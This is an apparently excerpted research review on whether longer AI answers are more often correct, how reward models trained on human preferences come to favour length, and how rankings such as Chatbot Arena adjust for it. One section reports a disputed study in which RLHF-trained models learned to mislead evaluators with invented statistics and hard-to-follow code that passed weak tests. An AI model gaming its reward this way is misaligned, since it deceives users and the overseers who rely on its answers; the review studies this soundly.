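Experts often rate longer answers higher, but their ratings can reflect how complete or well written an answer is as well as whether it is true. Length is a valid cue only if longer answers are more often right, which researchers can test by comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to questions with a fixed answer key. The results depend on the kind of question. Length was almost useless as a sign of correctness in a set of radiology questions, while in competition mathematics the wrong answers were much longer than the right ones.

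### Radiology answers from 34 models

In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models the same 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The models ranged from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got 37% right, to DeepSeek-R1, which got 88%, and included newer systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every question under two conditions. In one, it saw only the question and the options. In the other, it also received a report that a separate program had compiled from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. All models received the same report for a given question.

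| Condition | Responses correct | Median tokens, correct | Median tokens, wrong | Probability that a correct response is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74% | 280 | 256 | 52% |
| Question and report | 81% | 660 | 668 | 50% |

The last column is an AUC, calculated from the published effect sizes and written as a percentage. Length was little or no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

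The 24-token difference without the report is statistically significant (p = .020), mainly because each condition has 5,746 responses. It is small compared with how much length varies, since the middle half of correct responses spans a range of 334 tokens. The test also treats the 34 responses to each question as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The report more than doubled the typical length of a response, and accuracy rose as well. If the two conditions were combined, longer responses would therefore be correct more often, probably because the models had better information. Farajiamiri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing lengths only within each condition, but they combined all 34 models. If some models write much more than others, those differences could hide a relation between length and correctness within a single model.

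### What quiz players looked for

In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced quiz players formed teams with AI systems and competed in 24 games. For each part of a bonus question, a team first agreed on its own guess. It then saw guesses from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The team's first guess was right 42.8% of the time, a randomly picked AI guess 59.4%, and the final answer 81.7%.

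The researchers measured 57 features of each AI explanation. Software calculated 49 of them, such as word count and whether there were quotation marks, and GPT-4o rated the other eight, such as how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. The researchers then tested how often each feature alone could predict whether the AI's answer was correct, and how often it could predict which of two explanations the players chose. The table gives the results for word count and for the features that ranked among the top 15 for either prediction.

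| Feature of the explanation | Predicts a correct answer | Predicts the players' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shows understanding of the question | 76% | Not in top 15 |
| Cites specific clues as evidence | 74% | 58% |
| Shows knowledge of the subject | 74% | 56% |
| Contains quotation marks | Not in top 15 | 70% |
| Resembles the question in meaning | Not in top 15 | 66% |
| Average sentence length | Not in top 15 | 58% |
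| Number of sentences | Not in top 15 | 57% |
| Word count | Not in top 15 | Not in top 15 |

Word count ranked low on both lists. The lowest of the top 15 features for correctness scored 59%, which is about what someone would get by calling every AI answer correct. Word count was therefore little or no help to players in judging whether an answer was right. It also did little to predict their choices. The number of sentences predicted those choices with 57% accuracy, slightly better than a coin toss, but this figure is based on only 90 choices and has a margin of error of about ten points. It also does not show whether players favoured more sentences or fewer.

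Citing specific clues was the only feature in the top ten of both lists. In one game, one AI system agreed with the players' guess with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited clues, but the researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, so better systems may have cited more clues.

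GPT-4o's ratings for understanding are also less useful to readers who don't know the answer. If GPT-4o could answer a question itself, it may have given an explanation a high score partly because the explanation reached the same answer, which these readers can't check. They can more easily check whether an explanation cites a clue from the question.

The players were also unusually skilled readers. When they revised a guess, they mostly followed an answer that both AI systems gave or used their own knowledge, and they relied on an explanation in only 4.4% of the cases the researchers analysed. Someone asking one chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has no second AI answer and little knowledge to use, and may pay more attention to how the explanation looks.

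### Longer reasoning behind wrong answers

Reasoning traces tend to be longer for wrong answers than for right ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) collected ten responses to each question from two small reasoning models. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Model and questions | Average tokens, correct | Average tokens, wrong |
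|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

The limit of about 8,000 tokens per response may explain part of the difference, since some of the longest responses were probably wrong because the model ran out of space before finishing. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses were longer than correct ones in nearly all the models it tested, including at lengths well below the limit. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same for Qwen3-8B on three sets of math problems, as does *MolecularIQ* (2026) for ten leading models on chemistry problems.

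The evidence from medicine is more limited. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 8,118 characters of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones. The paper suggests treating reasoning under 5,000 characters as a practical sign of a reliable answer. However, its test statistics imply that R1 gave only about seven wrong answers, far too few to set a threshold.

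How well length separates right from wrong answers also varies. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Length alone separated their right and wrong answers with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93. The AUC was as high for ordinary models as for those specially trained in reasoning, but it fell in all eight, by 0.08 to 0.22, on problems of a different kind from those used to set up the test. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, who judged different questions, had an AUC of about 0.6 with default explanations.

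The paper argues that length is a useful signal on tasks where it varies a lot, such as competition mathematics, but less useful for multiple-choice and knowledge questions, where responses are often similar in length. This may partly explain the weak result in radiology.

A difference in averages is also weak evidence of whether any single answer is correct. On four sets of questions in *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but many right answers had longer traces than many wrong ones.

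### Hard questions lead to both long answers and errors

The main reason for this pattern is probably that hard questions take more steps to work through and are also easier to get wrong. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a question's difficulty for one model by the share of other models that got it wrong, which keeps the model's own mistakes out of the measure. On two sets of competition problems, the correlations between solution length and problem difficulty were 0.49 and 0.57.

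Failed solutions might be longer, which could explain the correlation between length and difficulty, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the problems that the model had solved. The correlations were similar, at 0.59 and 0.48, so models write more on harder problems even when they succeed. A reader can take a long solution as a sign of a harder problem, but that doesn't show that the solution is wrong.

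This can make length look like a sign of error. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and writes long answers to 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

| Questions | Short answers correct | Long answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Overall, short answers are correct 80% of the time and long ones only 50%. But among questions of the same difficulty, length makes no difference. Long answers are less accurate overall because they are more often responses to hard questions, so shortening them would not make them more accurate.

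The radiology results give a small real example of how combining easy and hard questions can reverse a comparison. With the report, the median correct response was longer than the median wrong one in each of the two question sets, by 3 tokens in one and 13 in the other. In the combined data, it was 8 tokens shorter. The set with longer responses was also harder, with 77% of responses correct compared with 88%, so most of the wrong responses came from it. None of these differences is statistically significant.

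### Several answers to the same question

Wrong answers can be longer than right ones even when a model answers the same question several times, so question difficulty does not fully explain the difference in length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models, and kept the problems with both right and wrong responses. Wrong responses were longer than right responses to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other.

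Su and colleagues sorted each question's ten responses from shortest to longest and calculated the accuracy at each position. Each position contains one response to every question, so the questions are equally hard at every position. Accuracy was highest for the shortest or second-shortest response in three of the four combinations of model and question set, and for the fourth-shortest in the other. It declined after the peak. Very short responses may leave out steps that the model needs, although the exact position of the peak could easily be due to chance.

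The decline has two plausible explanations. A model may reach the right answer early and then abandon it or introduce a mistake while checking. Or it may go wrong first and keep writing because its checks fail or it is stuck in a loop. Stopping earlier would save the right answer in the first case but only produce the wrong answer sooner in the second. Comparing the lengths of finished responses cannot distinguish between these explanations.

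The matched traces in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* suggest that extra wording alone does little harm, so the long wrong responses probably differ in reasoning as well as length.

### Making answers shorter

Asking for shorter answers might help if readers trust long ones too much, but it could also make the model less accurate. Su and colleagues trained models to favor their own shorter responses, without using information about which ones were correct. The models' accuracy remained fairly strong. Most of the reduction in length came from wrong responses, which were longer to begin with, but correct responses also became 10% to 25% shorter.

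Telling a model to be brief may have a different effect from the training used in that experiment. Su and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that models told to skip their thinking could still perform competitively. Neither result rules out a small loss of accuracy, or a larger one on hard questions. The two small models that Su and colleagues studied already tended to write too little on some problems beyond their ability, and asking for brevity could make this worse.

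Even a small loss of accuracy would matter, because the benefit of shorter explanations also seems small. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and readers accept 80% of the wrong ones, or 8 answers. If shorter explanations cut that rate to 75%, readers would accept 7.5 wrong answers on average. But if brevity also caused one more error, they would accept 75% of 11, or about 8.3, slightly more than the original 8.

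Shortening only the text that the reader sees is safer. A model can choose its answer before writing a short explanation, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, or work through a problem at length and then give a short reply. Asking for brevity is riskier when the model has to work through the problem in the reply itself.

### When length should change a reader's confidence

Readers have reason to be less confident in an answer when a model writes much more than it usually does on similar problems, particularly if they can't otherwise tell how hard the problem is. In the invented example, a reader who knows nothing about a question should expect an answer to be correct 65% of the time, but only 50% if it is long. A reader who already knows that the question is hard should expect 40% whatever the length. Caution is most justified in mathematics and similar problems where the full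 reasoning is visible, since the length of a summary may be a poor guide to how long the model worked.

Readers should generally ignore length when they compare answers from different models, since one model may be wordier than another. The same applies if someone asked for a long or short answer, or if the extra text is padding. It also makes sense to ignore length on multiple-choice and factual questions unless there is evidence that it predicts correctness for that model and type of question.

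Length alone is rarely a good reason to be more confident in an answer. The main exception is when an answer is so short that the model may have skipped necessary steps, and a somewhat longer one may be more reliable. Otherwise, the content of the extra text matters more. One quiz question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI system used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. That explanation is only one sentence long, but a reader who checks the arithmetic has good reason to be confident in the answer.

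## How reward models learn to prefer long answers

Longer answers are not reliably more correct, but a language model can learn to write them if its training rewards length. Developers usually train language models on raters' choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. Raters' choices can introduce a preference for length, which can grow when developers train the reward model or the language model.

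### Turning choices into scores

A rater says which of two answers is better, but the language model needs a score for every single answer. The standard way to get one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with the same reward each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer whose reward is 1 higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is 2 higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

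Developers adjust the reward model until it makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers, where one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that ignores length has an average loss of 0.693. If it gives the longer answer 0.405 more reward, it predicts the 60% rate and the loss falls to 0.673, the lowest possible value. If it gives the longer answer 2 points more, the loss rises to 0.927. Training therefore pushes the reward model to match the strength of the raters' preference,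 not exaggerate it.

### How many words outweigh an error

Inverting the formula shows that if one answer beats another with probability p, its reward is higher by ln(p / (1 − p)). In the example, an answer with 100 extra words wins 60% of otherwise equal comparisons, so the extra words add ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 to its reward. If the same raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of equal length 70% of the time, correctness adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847.

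If every further 100 words adds another 0.405, a wrong answer needs about 209 extra words to make up for its error (0.847 / 0.405 × 100). With 300 extra words, its lead is 3 × 0.405 − 0.847, or about 0.37, so it should win 59% of the time.

| Extra words in the wrong answer | Predicted chance that it beats the correct one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 49% |
| 300 | 59% |
| 400 | 68% |

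These raters give correctness twice as much weight as an extra 100 words. A wrong answer can still win if it is enough longer than the correct one, because the credit for length keeps growing with each added word and can exceed the fixed credit for correctness.

The example assumes that each extra 100 words has the same effect however long the answer already is. The effect must level off, since few people would choose a 5,000-word reply about the capital of Australia. The example also assumes that extra words help a wrong answer as much as a right one, although more text can give a rater more chances to notice the error. Finally, it assumes that raters choose as the formula describes and that the reward model learns their preferences perfectly.

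The invented length effect is also large. In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, the padded peer reviews were 487 words longer on average and had a 64% chance of scoring higher than the originals. If that were a Bradley-Terry probability, 100 words of padding would add about 0.12 to the reward, and it would take roughly 720 words to outweigh the error. This is only a rough guide, because the judges scored single reviews rather than choosing between two.

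Preference data can also fail to show whether raters wanted length or correctness. Suppose the correct answer is 100 words longer in every pair, and raters choose it 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.847. A reward model could attribute the whole gap to correctness or to the extra 100 words, and its loss would be the same. The two versions would disagree on a pair in which the wrong answer is 100 words longer. The correctness version predicts that raters choose the wrong answer 30% of the time, and the length version predicts 70%.

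*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons. An irrelevant feature may therefore look just like a relevant one, and collecting more of the same data does not solve the problem. In the example, the reward model would need pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

### From higher scores to longer answers

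In the last step of RLHF, developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this total reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

The second term is a penalty that grows when the new model gives an answer much more probability than the starting model did, and β sets its strength. It keeps the new model from producing text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores may be meaningless.

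This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis. The best new model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 0.405 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 1.5 when β = 1 and about 58 when β = 0.1.

Suppose the starting model writes the short, correct answer 90% of the time and the wrong answer with 300 extra words 10% of the time. Training with β = 1 raises the share of wrong answers to 14%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 82%, although raters would prefer the wrong answer in only 59% of direct comparisons. The language model can therefore end up with a much stronger preference for length than the raters have, even if the reward model copies their preferences perfectly.

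Developers often use even lower values of β. Lamparth and colleagues set it to 0.02 in one experiment. But a real training run stops after a limited number of steps, so it may not come close to the exact solution.

### The first evidence from trained summaries

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length, they used only posts where the poster's own summary had between 24 and 48 tokens. The models learned to write longer summaries anyway.

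Raters preferred the summaries of the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the original ones about 70% of the time. When the researchers controlled for length, this fell to about 65%, so most of the preference remained. When they compared this model with one of the same size trained only to imitate the original summaries, length explained more of the difference, about a third.

The control may remove some real quality along with the length bias. Raters scored the trained model's summaries higher on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, and covering more of a post usually takes more words. In one example, a man asks for tips before a trip to the beach. The imitating model mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago. The trained model's slightly longer summary usefully adds that this is his first ever date and that he is nervous, but it also ends with "Thanks!", which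 is padding. Because the researchers wanted summaries under 48 tokens, the experiment is weak evidence about chatbots whose answers can be any length.

In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters instead judged which summary made better use of its length budget. They had to imagine that each summary's budget equaled its actual length, so a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. The project had no comparison group of raters with ordinary instructions, so it is unclear how much the new question contributed to this result.

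### How much reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that length played a much larger role in answers to questions. They trained small language models (7 billion parameters) on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes to decide which answer people preferred. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them after an instruction to be unhelpful, so nobody rated the pairs.

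| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared each band's average reward before and after training. Better answers of the same length would have raised the reward within bands, but for WebGPT it barely rose. Nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers, which already had higher rewards.

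The estimate for WebGPT is less reliable because training more than doubled the length of the answers, so few length bands contained many answers from both before and after training. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, answers averaged 120 tokens, much closer to the original 100, and the share not due to length rose to 15%. That share was 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The figure for Stack may be high partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training and could not grow much.

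Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length, giving the highest reward to answers near a target number of tokens. A simulated panel of language models then compared the trained models' answers with those from the starting model. Models trained on length alone won 56% of the comparisons for WebGPT, 59% for Stack and 64% for RLCD. Models trained with the ordinary reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

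When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers from the starting model and picked the longest, these picks averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons for WebGPT. Answers from the model trained on length alone did better with an average of 118 tokens, so the panel was not simply favoring longer answers. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, which left the language model to fill the space with more description. If so, rewarding length alone produced elaboration as well as padding.

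These experiments show that the reward models of 2023 mostly taught language models to write more, at least on two of the three datasets. Language models judged the answers, so the experiments don't show whether human readers would have found the longer ones more convincing. They also didn't measure how often the answers were correct.

### Copying raters or exaggerating their preference

The reward models' scores in this study correlated strongly with answer length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Wang and colleagues describe this as the reward models amplifying a mild imbalance in the data.

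The correlations alone do not prove that, because a correlation measures how closely reward follows length, not how much reward each extra word adds. If several answers differ only in length and each extra word adds the same small reward, the correlation is 1, even if raters choose the longer answer only 51% of the time.

Better evidence comes from what the reward models learned during training. For most pairs, they gave the two answers nearly equal rewards, which suggests that they had trouble distinguishing the better one. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model that can't tell which answer is correct can still lower its loss a little by learning to favour longer answers.

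A reward model can learn to prefer long answers even when they don't win more often in its training data. For RLCD, the researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs still had a correlation of 0.62 between reward and length, so it must have learned the preference from something else in those answers.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models with people directly. They took 100 questions that users had asked in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on AI answers, and asked GPT-4o to make each answer longer without changing anything else. They then had it shorten the longer version and used the result as the comparison, so that any quirks introduced by rewriting should appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models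 scored it.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while most of the human judges preferred it in only 33.7%. Only 89 pairs had a clear majority, so the human figure has a margin of error of about ten points, which still leaves it below 50%. All three judges agreed on only about one in six of those pairs.

The four reward models all learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the correlation between length and the chosen answer was about the same as among the judges in the experiment, so the data seem to offer no simple reason for the models to favour longer answers. They may have learned this preference through other features. For instance, when only one answer in a training pair was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time, and structured answers may also tend to be longer.

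The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it at a similar rate, which suggests that the models had copied a real preference rather than exaggerated it. With jargon, the models chose the more technical version more often than people did, 47.5% of the time compared with 20.9%.

These percentages are not fully comparable, because a reward model counts as preferring the longer version even if it scores that version only slightly higher. If people chose the longer version 60% of the time in every pair, a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would give it the higher reward in every pair. But people in this experiment usually preferred the shorter version, so an accurate reward model should have favoured it more often too.

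The result seems to contradict the study of peer reviews, in which padding raised the scores. This might be because each judge of a peer review saw only one version, whereas people who see both versions of an answer side by side can notice that the longer one adds little. The rewriting may also have made the text worse to read, and some judges may have disliked the wording more than the length. In a published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "muscular fortification" and cortisol.

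### When the longer answer is wrong

Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers. They used a reward model trained on the same Skywork data and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired right and wrong answers in chat, programming, mathematics and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

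| Style of the right answer | Right answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| More detailed or formatted than the wrong one | 87.6% |
| Same style as the wrong one | 70.6% |
| Less detailed or formatted than the wrong one | 42.4% |

When the wrong answer had the richer style, the reward model scored it higher 57.6% of the time. Its closeness to the 59% in the invented example is a coincidence. The benchmark mixes extra detail with formatting, and in a third of the style combinations in the last row, both answers are detailed and only the formatting differs. The result still shows that a reward model trained on ordinary preference data can favour an error because of how it is presented.

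Some of the preference for longer answers may be reasonable, because they often contain more information. *One Bias After Another* cites Hu and colleagues (2025) for the view that length bias is more than an accidental correlation, and that researchers should separate a response's desirability from its information density. The share of pairs in which the longer answer wins does not show whether a reward model prefers information or padding.

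### Whether training makes errors more convincing

A language model trained on ratings could learn other ways to win approval for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from language models before and after RLHF. The evaluators did not know which model had written each answer.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the passage but only three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over ten minutes to read. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

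The researchers used three kinds of reward. For the questions about passages, they trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed two very simple tests. The table gives the wrong-answer acceptance rate for questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

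| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but people accepted more of them. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flaws in the reward were responsible, not the additional training itself.

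### What length could explain in these results

Length may have contributed to Wen and colleagues' results, but they do not report how long the answers were before and after training, so the results cannot show how much. They print one pair of arguments about open-access (free-to-read) journals. The original model's argument has about 110 words, while the trained model's has more than 150 and includes invented statistics. The evaluator who accepted the longer argument wrote that its "statement and statistics" supported the answer, which suggests that the apparent evidence mattered more than the length.

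The other examples also suggest that an answer's content affects how easily people spot its errors. The original model's explanations sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made the errors easy to spot. The trained model's explanations supported the same answer throughout, and their mistakes in reasoning were harder to see. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people likewise accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

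The programs are the clearest evidence that the effect does not require length. Their reward was based on two tests, not length, yet evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 points. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to follow, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the models to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a blog post of the same name, they call their experimental evidence partial but argue that the bugs alone are enough to put the study's conclusions in doubt.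 In a version on the forum LessWrong, they say they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

The paper lists the model's training input for the passage questions as the question and the two options, without the passage. If that is accurate, the model had no text to draw on and could do little but guess and invent evidence. A chatbot that has the relevant document would have other ways to earn a high reward. The rise of about 24 points is therefore a poor estimate of what RLHF does in ordinary products, even if the evaluators' judgements were completely reliable.

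### The links that researchers have measured

None of these studies covers the whole process, from raters preferring long answers to readers believing a wrong answer. They examine separate steps, with different models and different people.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People reward extra words that add nothing | Yes for peer reviews (Goldberg and colleagues), but people preferred the shorter version of chatbot answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
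| Longer answers win more often in preference data | Measured, without separating padding from useful content (Singhal and colleagues) |
| Reward models favour length more than people do | Measured for four models trained on one collection of data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Reward models score long wrong answers above short right ones | Measured together with formatting (Wang and colleagues) |
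| Training on these rewards makes answers longer | Measured for small models from 2023 (Singhal and colleagues) |
| Training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing | Measured, but disputed (Wen and colleagues) |
| Added length is what makes them more convincing | Not measured |

To test the last link, researchers could train two copies of one language model, using reward models that differ only in how they treat length. Readers would then judge wrong answers from both copies to the same questions. If readers accepted more wrong answers from the copy trained to write at length, the researchers could cut the padding from those answers, keep every claim, and test them on new readers. If acceptance stayed as high, the training would have made the arguments more persuasive, and cutting padding would do little to protect readers.

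## Correcting rankings and reward models for length

Length control is any statistical or training method meant to remove the effect of length from a score. Researchers use it in public rankings, where long answers can win votes for a weaker model, and in reward models, where length can raise the score of a worse answer. It can greatly change the results, but it can also remove credit for useful detail or replace one bias with another.

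### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, which gives each model a strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds a term for length:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γd), where d = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

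Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their answers in tokens, and γ is the length coefficient. Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so an answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives d = 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

The regression can separate strength from length because the difference in length varies from vote to vote. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is much longer, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. The strength scores then estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

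With all four style terms in the formula, the length coefficient was 0.249, and the three formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. With length as the only style term, the length coefficient was 0.267. LMSYS rescaled d before fitting the formula but did not define the rescaling in the post. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is common, an answer longer by that amount would win 56% of votes between equally strong models.

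The table shows how the overall ranks of six models changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the adjustment and were up to 14 places apart after it. Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini moved further when LMSYS controlled only for formatting. This may be partly because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the formatting terms probably picked up some of the effect of length. A small change in score can also move a model several places when many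 models have similar scores.

The site now belongs to a company called Arena, formerly LMArena. The company's published leaderboard code includes an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for the style-controlled rankings, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, the company still uses style control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added two more terms in May 2026, after it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

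Other rankings use the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

### How the adjustment changes a win rate

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's answers are always 400 words long while B's are 200. The log-odds of a win are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, and d = (400 − 200) / (400 + 200) = 0.33. If the length coefficient is 0.6 for each unit of d, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.205 corresponds to a win rate of 55%, so A is still the stronger model, but about half of its lead came from length.

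The coefficient of 0.6 is invented and applies to the plain ratio, so it is not comparable with LMSYS's 0.249. If A's answers were always twice as long, the coefficient could not be estimated from these votes alone. Estimating it would require votes on other pairs of models, or on prompts where the difference in length was larger or smaller.

The main objection is that the adjustment also removes credit for useful detail. Suppose the extra 200 words often contain something voters need, such as a warning about a drug interaction. Voters choose the answer for the warning, but the formula accounts only for the fact that a longer answer won. If useful content accounted for half of the 0.2, the fair adjustment would be 0.1 and A's adjusted win rate would be 58%, but the votes do not show the actual share.

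LMSYS acknowledges in its post that length may correlate with quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question includes the steps. It proposes randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

An adjusted win rate is also a prediction about answers that nobody has seen. If A had to answer in 200 words, it might drop its padding and lose very few votes, or drop the warning and lose many. The adjustment also doesn't correct for errors that persuade voters for reasons other than style, so a short, wrong answer that most voters believe still counts in its model's favour.

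### Length control for machine judges

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model acts as a judge, comparing a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. It fits a formula that predicts the judge's choices from several features, including the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero.

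This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. It also made it harder for developers to raise a model's score by changing how much it writes. The better match with human votes suggests that the machine judge had given length more weight than the voters did, but it does not show how much weight length deserves. The adjusted scores may still have a length bias, because the Arena ranking used for comparison had not been adjusted for length. Chatbot Arena introduced style control several months after the benchmark came out.

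### Reward models on concise and verbose mathematics

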